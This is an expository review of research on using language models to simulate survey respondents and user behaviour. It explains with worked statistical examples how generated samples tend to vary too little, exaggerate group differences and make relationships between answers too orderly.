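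| | ANES, 2016 and 2020 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the gap since 2012 | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 31.4 points | 16.1 points |
| Respondents needed for a 99% chance of detecting the rise | about 300 | 33 |

The variance ratio of 0.26 alone makes the estimate of the required sample size 3.8 times too small. The exaggerated rise makes it another 2.6 times too small.

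Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. ChatGPT therefore produced too little disagreement within each party and too much between them. This also distorted how respondents' traits related to their ratings. In regressions, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the real data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign.

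The results depended on the prompt and the date it was run. Leaving out the demographic traits hardly changed the error, but leaving out the political ones greatly increased it for parties, ideological groups, Muslims, and gay men and lesbians. The team ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The July ratings, which followed an update by OpenAI, were less extreme at both ends of the scale.

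More recent silicon samples can be more consistent with one another without being more accurate. In *Consistently Wrong*, Jahn, Klinke and colleagues generated 21 datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and repeated a survey on plant-based meat with real people in three weekly waves. According to a summary by CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), the generated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing one another, but not as good at reproducing real people's answers.

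### Differences within groups and between groups

Work from 2026 found similar errors with newer models. Smith's Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to give some answers nearly unanimously. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found the related problem described in its title in simulated answers to the European Social Survey.

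In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models against ten US and Canadian surveys on topics from health to crime. Depending on the topic, the models either exaggerated or understated differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. For example, they erased group differences in reported access to services, but on other questions they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

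Ratto also compared the models with a simple baseline, which gives every group the average answer of the whole survey. The models did worse, which can happen even if a model correctly identifies which group is more favourable. Suppose 48% of men and 52% of women support a policy. The baseline gives both groups 50% and is off by 2 points for each. A model that gives 35% for men and 65% for women has the order right but is off by 13 points for each.

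### Why ordinary predictions are narrow too

Like language models, some other predictors produce output that varies too little. For the European survey on AI, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared four language models with conventional statistical models trained on other respondents' real answers. Both kinds of model received the same detailed profiles, which included occupation, life satisfaction, political interest and trust in institutions.

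The table shows the standard deviation of each model's answers divided by that of the real answers, for three indices of attitudes to AI. The last column shows the correlation between people's real and predicted scores on the first index. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, represents the conventional models.

| | General attitudes | Effects on work | Uses in the workplace | Correlation, general attitudes |
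| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The random forest's predictions had about half the real spread. A narrower spread is expected, not a defect, because the predictions estimate the average for people with the same traits, as ChatGPT's predictions of Americans' incomes do. A correlation of 0.52 means the profile accounted for about 27% (0.52 squared) of the variance in general attitudes. The other 73% is disagreement that the random forest couldn't predict and so left out.

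A simulated survey has to reproduce the disagreement among people with the same profile, which makes it worse at predicting individual answers. A perfect simulator would draw each answer at random from the real answers of people with the same profile, and its standard deviation ratio would be 1. But if the random forest has found everything the profiles can predict, the simulator's correlation with the actual respondents would be only 0.27, because its answers and theirs would share only the predictable part. Its mean squared error would be 0.49, twice the random forest's 0.246. Ranking models by how well they predict individuals therefore favours mode collapse. Claude had the lowest error of the four language models, at 0.292, partly because its answers varied so little.

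The same figures give a rough estimate of whether each model exaggerates the differences between kinds of people. Multiplying a model's correlation by its standard deviation ratio and dividing by 0.27 gives the average change in its answers when the expected real answer changes by one point. This is about 0.8 for Claude, 1.1 for Gemini, 1.2 for GPT and 1.8 for Grok. These values are too high if the profiles contain information that the random forest missed, but Grok's is so far above 1 that it probably did exaggerate, and that some of its extra variety was probably stereotyping rather than realistic disagreement.

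On the workplace index, which covers uses such as recruitment, monitoring and automated dismissal, the answers from all four language models were less favourable to AI than those of real Europeans, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4. So simulated respondents are not always more positive than real ones.

### Forty-five models on twenty datasets

Results from one survey may not hold for others. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and economic choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. They had 45 models estimate how a described group would answer, and compared each estimate with a uniform distribution:

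S = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform))

A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than the uniform distribution. (For the published scores, Hu and colleagues replaced the denominator with its average over the dataset, because it is zero when people's answers are evenly split.)

The earlier ratings from 1 to 5 show how harsh this score can be. The uniform distribution has a total variation distance of 0.2 from the real ratings and scores 0, while the collapsed ratings have a distance of 0.4 and score −100. A model halfway between the real and the collapsed ratings also has a distance of 0.2 and scores 0, although it is too concentrated and the uniform distribution is too spread out.

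The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its error was 59% of the uniform distribution's. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Hu and colleagues conclude that even the best model's estimates are closer to a uniform distribution than to people's answers. This doesn't follow from the score, which doesn't measure how far the model's estimates are from the uniform distribution. The estimates could instead be too concentrated.

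Larger models did better, but more computation at the time of answering didn't help. Post-training improved the estimates on questions where most people agree and made them worse on questions where people are divided. One would expect this if post-training concentrates a model's answers, since concentrated answers are correct when people agree. The models had particular trouble with religious and ideological groups.

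### Lives reduced to a few types

Even if a model gets every answer's share right, it can combine the answers into the wrong lives. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, argue that generated data should reproduce the statistical patterns of a population, just as a representative survey does. Their benchmark, SSDataBench, tests five kinds of pattern:

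- the distribution of a single variable, such as years of schooling
- the association between two variables, such as schooling and income
- the prediction of an outcome from several variables at once
- the distribution of sequences of life events, such as finding a job, marrying and having a child
- the association between these sequences and people's characteristics.

Xie and colleagues tested 15 models against seven surveys. Four follow the same people over many years: the National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth and Add Health in the United States, the China Family Panel Studies, and Understanding Society in Britain. The other three are snapshots of the American population: the census, the Current Population Survey's annual supplement and the General Social Survey.

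An invented example shows why sequences need their own test:

| Life course | Real share | Generated share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marries, then has a child | 50% | 70% |
| Has a child, then marries | 20% | 0% |
| Marries, has no child | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

In both datasets, 90% of people marry and 70% have children. The association between marriage and parenthood is also the same, so the generated data would pass the first two kinds of test. But nobody in the generated data had a child before marrying. The collision ratio for life courses is 0.54/0.34, or about 1.6, which indicates mode collapse.

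The models strongly tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. This can also make the relations between variables too regular, because traits that only sometimes occur together in reality always do so within a type. The prompts in these tests contained little information about each person. Xie and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training on social science data makes the patterns more realistic.

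### Predictions by the newest models

Models from the second half of 2026 are good at predicting what households will do, but still give the most typical answer too often. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 32 tasks from six US household surveys. The models were given a description of a household, its recent history and the state of the economy, and predicted the household's next answers. Fable 5.1 nearly matched a conventional statistical model trained separately for each task.

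One task was to predict whether unemployed workers would still be unemployed a month later. About half were, but Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that 94% to 100% would be. The three models also missed every worker who had stopped looking for work or otherwise left the labour force. On five of the nine categorical tasks, GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome for every household.

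Always predicting the most likely outcome can be the right strategy for a forecaster who gets only one guess per person. If every worker has a 55% chance of staying unemployed, the best guess for each of them is "still unemployed", so the forecaster gives that answer 100% of the time. But if these guesses were used as a simulated population, almost nobody in it would find a job. The results are therefore strong evidence against using such predictions as data, but weaker evidence about what the models have learned.

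The models also misjudged the typical household. One survey asked how much of a permanent 10% rise in income people would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, but the three models predicted 30% to 40%. On questions about probabilities, such as the chance of high inflation, no model did better than assuming that each household would repeat its previous answer. More than a quarter of households gave exactly the same probabilities as before, and the models underestimated how persistent people's beliefs are.

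### Answers that are close to uniform

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found the opposite of mode collapse. They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without using personas. They measured the probability that each model's next token would be "A", "B" or another option letter, and compared these probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

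The option letters affected the probabilities more than the content of the questions did. Every model had a substantial bias in how often it chose A, and many of the smaller ones chose a single letter nearly all the time. To remove this bias, the researchers averaged the probabilities over different orders of the options. The averages were close to uniform for nearly every question. Men and women are almost equally common but very few people have given birth in the past year, so the answers to these two questions should have very different entropies, but the models' answers did not. On average across questions, the models' answers were no closer to those of the US population than to a uniform distribution.

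Post-training had little effect on this, although it seemed to bring the answers of models with more than 70 billion parameters closer to the census. The models' answers were also over-dispersed, with higher entropy than those of any human population in the comparison.

But for the smallest models, averaging over answer orders creates much of this over-dispersion. Suppose a model always chooses option A on a yes-or-no question about childbirth, regardless of which answer is listed there. If "yes" is always option A, the model answers "yes" every time, which is complete mode collapse. Putting "yes" first in only half the prompts makes its average answer 50% "yes" and 50% "no", which is as spread out as possible.

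Near-uniform answers can also make a model falsely appear to represent some groups better than others. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each, while 55% of one group and 90% of another say "yes". The total variation distance from the model's answers is 0.05 for the first group and 0.40 for the second, so the model seems to represent the first group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this explained why models appeared aligned with particular groups in the census data and in other surveys used by earlier studies.

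### How the collection method changes the verdict

A researcher can read a model's token probabilities, sample answers, average several answers for each persona, or ask for a distribution in percentages. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose all respondents share one persona, and the model's probabilities for ratings from 1 to 5 match the real shares exactly (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1). The real ratings have a variance of 1.2.

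| What the researcher collects | Variance | Variance ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities, or one answer per person at temperature 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| One answer per person at temperature 2 | 1.59 | 1.32 |
| One answer per person at temperature 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| One answer per person at temperature 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The average of 30 answers per person at temperature 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The model's knowledge is perfect in every row, yet the data ranges from over-dispersed to completely collapsed. Averaging reduces variation almost as much as setting the temperature to 0, because it removes the disagreement among people with the same persona. The feeling thermometer study used the average of 30 ratings for most comparisons, but only the first rating for each profile to calculate uncertainty.

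Temperature often matters less in practice than in this example, where raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 would increase the variance from 0.07 to 1.2. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and found only small differences when they repeated the test at 0.2 and 1.0 with GPT, Gemini and Grok. Most of the variety in these models' answers must therefore have come from differences between the profiles rather than from randomness in the answers for each profile.

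Models can also be asked to state what percentage of respondents would choose each answer. Hu and colleagues found that post-trained models' stated distributions were consistently and substantially more accurate than their token probabilities, much as GPT-4o could state a 70/30 split but couldn't sample from it. They therefore used stated distributions for post-trained models and token probabilities for base models. This gives each kind of model its best chance, but a difference in score between the two kinds may reflect the method as well as the training.

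The findings on thermometers and census questions are therefore compatible. ChatGPT's sampled answers varied too little when it had a detailed persona, and models without a persona had averaged letter probabilities that were too even. Only the first result concerns the data people usually generate, which is individual answers from many personas.

### Errors in the surveys themselves

Surveys are imperfect reference distributions, so some of the difference between simulated and real answers may come from errors in the survey. Sampling error is the smallest of these. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, much smaller than many of the errors above.

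Non-response is more worrying. The cumulative response rate of the same survey was 3%, counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. Pollsters give more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, but this can't correct for differences they haven't measured. If people with strong opinions are more willing to take part, the survey overstates disagreement, and an accurate simulation will look too narrow. If people with unusual lives are harder to reach, the survey understates how much people vary, and an accurate simulation will look too diverse.

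Careless and fake respondents can make rare answers look much more common, particularly in opt-in polls, which anyone can join. If 2% of people would truthfully answer "yes" to a question, but 5% of respondents choose "yes" or "no" at random, the survey will report 4.4%. A model that gives the true figure of 2% will then seem to answer "yes" too rarely. Removing such respondents is difficult. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods and found that matching respondents to voter records increased the error because it removed genuine people.

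Comparing random halves of the human sample, as Cummins did, shows how much difference to expect from chance, but both halves share the survey's biases. Repeating the comparison with a second survey that recruits people differently would be a better check. Still, survey error can't plausibly explain why a model predicts that nearly all unemployed people will stay unemployed when half of them don't.

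### What a persona leaves out

Another objection is that the comparison is unfair because a persona contains only a few facts, whereas real respondents answer from a lifetime of experience. This is a good reason not to expect a model to predict each person's answer, but it doesn't explain why the sample as a whole varies too little. By the law of total variance, if personas contain less information, the variance between their average answers is smaller, but the average variance among people who fit the same persona is larger by the same amount. A good simulator would therefore give more varied answers to a vague persona than to a detailed one, and the total variance would stay the same.

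Adding more detail to the profiles doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The European profiles were detailed, but Claude's answers had only about half the spread of the real ones. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) tested "digital twins", personas based on particular real people. They gave poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

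### Surveys that the model may have seen

The results of well-known surveys are widely available online, so a model may have learned them in training. Its answers would then look more realistic than they would for a new question. The political scientists who used the ANES considered it an easy test for this reason, among others, and ChatGPT did significantly worse on other questions and surveys. The polling company Verasight found a similar limit in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* The strongest simulation it could build reproduced overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and within subgroups. Verasight has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it surveys real people.

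In HouseholdBench, Huang and colleagues tested the models separately on survey data released after 16 February 2026, which was after most of the models' training data ended. The models did about as well on this data as on older data, so memorisation probably doesn't explain their accuracy. But records of individual households are less likely to appear in training data than the headline percentages of a famous poll. Memorisation is therefore a greater concern for studies that ask a model for the distribution of answers, as SimBench does. If memorisation did affect those studies' results, the models' errors on unfamiliar questions are probably larger than the published ones.

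Even a match with a new survey wouldn't show that a model can predict how people respond to change. Suppose reading an article raises people's average rating from 3.0 to 3.2. A model that gives the correct distribution of ratings before the article but predicts no change misses this effect, while one that predicts averages of 3.5 and 3.7 gets the effect right despite being less realistic. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether realistic models estimate effects better, using three models and an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely a model's answers resembled the real ones was only weakly related to how well it estimated the effects, and choosing the most realistic models or prompts could make the estimates worse.

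## Relationships between variables that are too orderly

A simulated survey can match the real distribution of answers to each question but overstate how strongly the answers are related. Suppose 60% of people in cities and 40% of people in the countryside support a new tax, and half the population lives in each. A model that gives each persona its group's most common answer will have every city dweller support the tax and every country dweller oppose it. Overall support is still 50%, so the marginal distributions of place and opinion are both correct. But the correlation between place and opinion is 0.2 among real people and 1 in the generated data.

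### When every persona gets its group's average

For numerical answers, the law of total variance gives the size of this distortion. Let μ(c) be the average answer of people who fit persona c, and suppose that the total variance is 1 and the persona explains 20% of it. The variance of μ(c) is then 0.2, and the other 0.8 is disagreement among people who share a persona. The unexplained part of an answer is uncorrelated with μ(c), so the covariance of μ(c) and Y equals the variance of μ(c). The correlation between predictor and answer is therefore

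corr(μ(c), Y) = 0.2 / (√0.2 × √1) = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

A model that answers μ(c) for every persona keeps only the explained variance. The standard deviation of the answers falls from 1 to √0.2, about 0.45, and the correlation between predictor and answer rises from 0.45 to 1.

The relationships between answers change even more. If two attitudes both depend on μ(c) in this way and have nothing else in common, their correlation is 0.2 among real people and 1 in the generated data. The table also includes a model that keeps a quarter of the unexplained variance.

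| | Real people | Model keeps a quarter | Model keeps none | Model keeps none, answers then stretched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Correlation of predictor and answer | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation of the two attitudes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the answer when the predictor rises by one standard deviation | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |

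The last column shows the answers after their distances from the average were multiplied by 2.24 to make up for too little variation. If everything follows a bell curve, the marginal distribution now matches the real one exactly. But the correlations are still 1, and the predictor's effect, which was correct before, is now more than twice its real size.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, suggest that models underrepresent minority opinions because they maximise accuracy. If a share pᵢ of people hold belief i and a model gives that answer with probability qᵢ, the chance of matching a random person is Σ pᵢqᵢ. This is at most the largest pᵢ, which a model reaches by always giving the most common answer. With a 60/40 split, doing so matches 60% of people, while copying the real shares matches 52%. In line with this, GPT-4 and three Llama models severely underrepresented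 minority opinions on abortion and unauthorised immigration.

The proof applies only if training rewards a model for giving the same answer as the real one. A base model learning to predict text is instead rewarded by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real answer, so it does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its real share. If the explanation is right, the cause is therefore more likely to be post-training than the training of the base model.

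### How strongly one opinion predicts another

Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how strongly a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. Among real people it is fairly weak. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) had 28 models answer 52 questions about attitudes as personas with demographic traits, and compared the answers with those in the 2024 General Social Survey.

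They used polychoric correlations, which suit answers on short ordered scales. The method assumes that each answer reflects a hidden continuous opinion and estimates the correlation between those opinions. For example, if half of people say "yes" to each of two questions and a third of people say "yes" to both, the ordinary correlation is 0.33 but the polychoric correlation is 0.5.

Barrie and Cerina then summarised all the correlations in two ways. One is the share of variance that the first principal component explains. This component is the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variance, such as a left-right scale. Its share would be about 2% if the 52 questions were unrelated, 12% if every pair had a correlation of 0.1, and 31% if every pair had a correlation of 0.3.

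The other summary, effective dependence, uses the determinant of the correlation matrix R. For m questions, the usual definition is

effective dependence = 1 − |R|^(1/m)

Effective dependence is 0 when no answers are correlated and 1 when some answer follows exactly from the others. With 52 questions, it is 0.07 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1, and 0.26 if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. It also detects structure that the first component misses. If the questions form 26 unrelated pairs with a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, the first component explains only 4% of the variance, but effective dependence is 0.56.

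The personas' answers had substantially more constraint than real people's. Controlling for the personas' traits reduced constraint far more in the models' answers than in people's, as expected if the traits explain too much of the models' answers. The models also overemphasised the main dimension of American opinion and lacked secondary structure, the ways people who agree on the main dimension still differ.

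Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the excess in three US surveys. They gave each persona a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, had correlations 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong as those of real people. Between two samples of real people, the same ratio was at most 1.08. These are the results for a survey with 14 questions, as ratios to the human values:

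| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlations between unrelated subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest errors, but it answered all of a persona's questions in one response, while the other two models answered each question separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made its answers more consistent.

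Models don't always exaggerate the differences between groups. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer 68 questions about work in the role of real Lithuanian employees, then changed one trait at a time. Changing a non-manager to a manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, less than the real difference of 0.44, though that figure rests on only 15 employees with secondary education. Gender made no significant difference among the real employees, and changing it moved the models' answers by 0.06.

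The same models reproduced differences between groups accurately, but they made answers to different questions too strongly correlated. One test takes the ratio of the correlations between questions from two different scales to the correlations between questions within each scale. By convention, a ratio above 0.85 means that the two scales are hardly distinguishable. On average, 67% of pairs of scales exceeded this limit in the generated data, compared with 33% in the real data.

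### Fitting the questions one at a time

Correcting each question's marginal distribution doesn't correct the relations between questions. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the generated answers to match the real share of people giving each answer, correlations between unrelated subjects in the 14-question survey were still 1.54 and 2.43 times those in the human answers.

Relations can also be too weak. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned models on real answers to single questions and then sampled every answer separately. They checked the results with Cronbach's α, a standard measure of how consistently a person answers related questions. For r questions with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

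α = rρ / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

Four questions whose answers all correlate with one another at 0.5 have a Cronbach's α of 0.8. On a survey of teachers' confidence in their own abilities, in countries absent from the training data, a fine-tuned Qwen model had an average JS divergence of only 0.012 per question. But its α differed from the real one by 0.772 on average. Since α is at most 1, the model's answers to related questions must have been almost unrelated. A second version learned from complete questionnaires, and the researchers reweighted its output to match the first version's share of each answer. The JS divergence stayed at 0.012, and the error in α fell to 0.003.

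Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a similar trade-off with a small model, Phi-3. Versions fine-tuned on Reddit posts from particular groups matched the marginal distributions of the World Values Survey better than Phi-3 with personas did, but they were worse at reproducing the correlations between questions. Their pattern of correlations had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human pattern, compared with 0.16 for the personas and 0.999 between two halves of the human data.

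These correlations describe how groups differ, because Williams and colleagues calculated them from the average answers of ten groups. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) prove in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that shuffling each question's answers among the people in a group doesn't change the score. The score can therefore be perfect even if no simulated person has a realistic combination of answers.

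Kumagae and Kaneko instead compare whole people, treating each respondent's answers to 100 questions as one point and measuring the distance from each real person to the nearest generated one. Their respondent coverage gap is the 95th percentile of these distances, divided by the same percentile for distances between real people. A second human sample scores about 1, and higher values mean that some real people have no close counterpart in the generated data.

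They compared six models with two simple generators. The first draws the answer to each question independently, using the real-world share of each answer, so it ignores any relation between questions. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
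| Language models with corrected marginal distributions | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The simple generators had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they used for the test. Still, correcting each question separately didn't make any model perform as well as the copula.

Distances in the other direction, from each generated person to the nearest real one, show that the models failed in different ways. People generated by Llama 3.3, Gemma 4 and Gemini Flash-Lite were too close to typical respondents, which is excess order. In the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b produced combinations of answers unusually far from those of any real person, which is closer to disorder.

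Some recent models may do better. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up to the Lithuanian audit, the best models scored 0.78 for reproducing correlations, while a second sample of real people scored 0.73. Choosing the best of many models after the test inflates their score, and the follow-up does not treat this result as parity with real respondents.

### Countries without individuals

Generated data can reproduce some differences between groups but almost none between individuals. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* had two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answer 42 questions as European Social Survey respondents from 30 countries. When Qwen's personas contained only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation between real and simulated country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52.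 The country's name alone did just as well, and longer profiles did not consistently improve the results.

Within countries, the median correlation between real and simulated answers was below 0.03 for both models, compared with 0.21 for an ordinary regression on five demographic traits. A repeat of the test showed that 95% of the variation Qwen produced within countries was random. Its answers were therefore not too orderly, though they were too narrow, with only about 60% of the real standard deviation.

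The differences between countries were also too small. The generated country averages had at most 28% of the real spread, and they were too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 scale points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria. Averaging the survey results of each country's neighbours ranked the countries about as well, with less than a third of the error.

The answer format could even reverse a relationship. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions, ten of which had scales that ran against their wording. Labelling both ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem. A negative correlation in generated data may therefore arise because the model reversed the scale, rather than because it learned something false about the countries.

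These results are compatible with the excess order in American surveys. When a model answers each question separately, only the persona can link one answer to another. The American personas included party and ideology, and the models inferred too much from them. The European profiles mentioned party only in generic terms, and the small models made little use of personal details, so little linked the answers.

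### Idealised people

A model that writes its own personas can introduce bias before any survey begins. *The Personality Trap* (2026) examined personas that models wrote from personality test scores alone and found that most had jobs that require a high level of education. This shift in the average level of education will carry over into any opinion that depends on education, even if the model reproduces the relation between the two exactly.

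According to *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation* (2026), demographic traits explain only about 1.5% of the variance in how similar people's answers are, so a model simulating a person from those traits has to invent a lot. If it fills the gap with whatever seems typical of the group, group membership will predict the simulated answers far more strongly than it predicts real ones.

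Race and wording can be too closely related in generated personas. *A Tale of Two Identities* compared 1,512 personas generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek with texts that people had written. The models disproportionately emphasised racial markers and used too much culturally coded language. A reader could therefore probably guess a generated person's race from the text more easily than a real person's.

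*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) compares four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities and distinguishes two harms. A model misportrays a group when its answers resemble what outsiders think of the group more than what members say themselves. It flattens a group when it leaves out the differences among members. Misportrayal can occur even when the answers vary a realistic amount. Flattening is mode collapse within the group, and it makes identity a stronger predictor in the generated data than it is among real people.

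Socially desirable answers mainly shift the average. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) notes that questionnaire items often reveal what they measure, so a model can give the answer that looks best. If every simulated employee rates their diligence one point too high, the correlations don't change. But if the model makes some employees good at everything and others bad at everything, separate qualities become hard to tell apart in the data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found signs of this on all four of their questionnaires, where a single general factor explained too much of the questions' shared variance.

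Answers that are too accurate can have the opposite effect and erase a relationship between variables. Suppose 60% of people know the answer to a quiz question, and educated people know it more often. If every simulated person answers correctly, the average is too high and the relationship with education disappears, because the answers don't vary.

Simulated people can also be too consistent over time. Bang and colleagues compared real people's answers to the same questions ten days apart and found that 8.1% had crossed the scale's midpoint. After they adjusted the generated answers to match the real shares in each party, all but one of the persona types they tried with Gemma crossed the midpoint less often.

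### Effects that look larger and more certain than they are

Excess order makes weak relationships easy to find. In the earlier calculation, keeping a quarter of the unexplained variance raised the correlation between two attitudes from 0.2 to 0.5. A correlation of 0.2 needs 97 respondents to be significant at the 5% level, but one of 0.5 needs only 16. Generating more respondents makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the model's correlation rather than the real population's.

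Simulated experiments can have the same problem. Bang and colleagues used language-model personas to repeat an experiment in which people read news-style messages about topics such as crime and health care, then gave their views on federal spending. The messages moved real people's views on the same topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but moved Qwen's personas by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45. Qwen predicted which messages affected which views (a correlation of 0.85), so the simulation was useful for the pattern of effects but not their size. A researcher needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, but would recruit only about 40 per group if they relied on Qwen's estimate.

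Data that are too orderly can also support a false theory. In the Lithuanian data, employees' attitudes to change were related to their performance through their engagement at work, with an indirect effect of 0.16. In data generated by five models, this effect was between 0.69 and 1.19. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested seven indirect effects that were not significant among the real employees, and four of them were significant in the generated data. When they trained a statistical model on generated answers and tested it on real people, its average R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The same kind of model trained on real answers reached 0.28.

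## Simulated behaviour compared with logged behaviour

Surveys depend on what people say about themselves, while logs record what they did, such as which videos they skipped, when they put their phone down, and what they typed to customer service when they were annoyed. Logs include errors, long gaps and irregular timing, which few people would report in a survey. Logs also cover the same person over time, so researchers can use them to check whether a simulated person has stable habits.

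Chen and colleagues used Kuaishou logs of 2.12 million interactions by 200 people over three months. Real users responded positively, for example by liking or buying something, less than 10% of the times they could have. Simulators such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated this engagement by 40–60%.

To test whether simulated users were too alike, the researchers described each user by the rates of 19 actions. They then divided the typical distance between parts of one user's history by the typical distance between different users. A ratio of 1 would mean that parts of one user's history differ as much as different users do. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones.

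A high ratio means individuality is missing, but it doesn't prove mode collapse. A simulator that drew every action at random from the whole population's actions would get the share of each action right, but its ratio would still be about 1.

Simulated interests can also be too stable. On average, 63% of the interest categories in a real user's log over two consecutive days appeared on only one of the days. In LoCoMo, an older synthetic dataset, the figure was 17%. LoCoMo contains conversations instead of video viewing, which may account for part of the difference.

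### Reviewers with nearly identical tastes

*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared generated personas with about 268,000 people who had reviewed products on Amazon. It used a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers item A to item B is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b measure how much the person likes each item. The study used the reviewers' histories to learn vectors that represent their tastes. It then had personas react to a set of test products and used the reactions to place the personas in the same space. Some personas were free-form and others started from a real reviewer's history.

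A real history made one measure of the distance between the two distributions about 30 times smaller. Even so, coverage was only 4.6% to 9.4%, so more than 90% of real reviewers had no persona nearby. The average cosine similarity between personas in the same group was 0.94 to 0.99 (angles of about 8 to 20 degrees between their tastes), compared with 0.56 to 0.68 (47 to 56 degrees) for matched real reviewers. Coverage would also be low if there were few personas, but the average cosine similarity doesn't depend on their number.

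The personas still ranked products with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. Such accuracy is possible even with almost complete collapse, because identical personas that always chose the more popular product could score just as well. The compression appeared with both open models in the study and in all four product groups.

### A day with almost no work

*Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (Xia, Kuang and Hu, 2026) compares simulated weekdays in Philadelphia with diaries from the American Time Use Survey. The diaries are self-reports, but they cover the whole day, which makes them more like a log than an ordinary questionnaire is. In the baseline simulation, a language model decided what each agent did next without any data on real routines. Agents spent much of the day on biological needs, such as eating and sleeping, and employed agents did almost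 no work. The correlation between simulated and real activity profiles was 0.528. The JS divergence was only 0.033, low enough to make the simulation look realistic despite the missing work.

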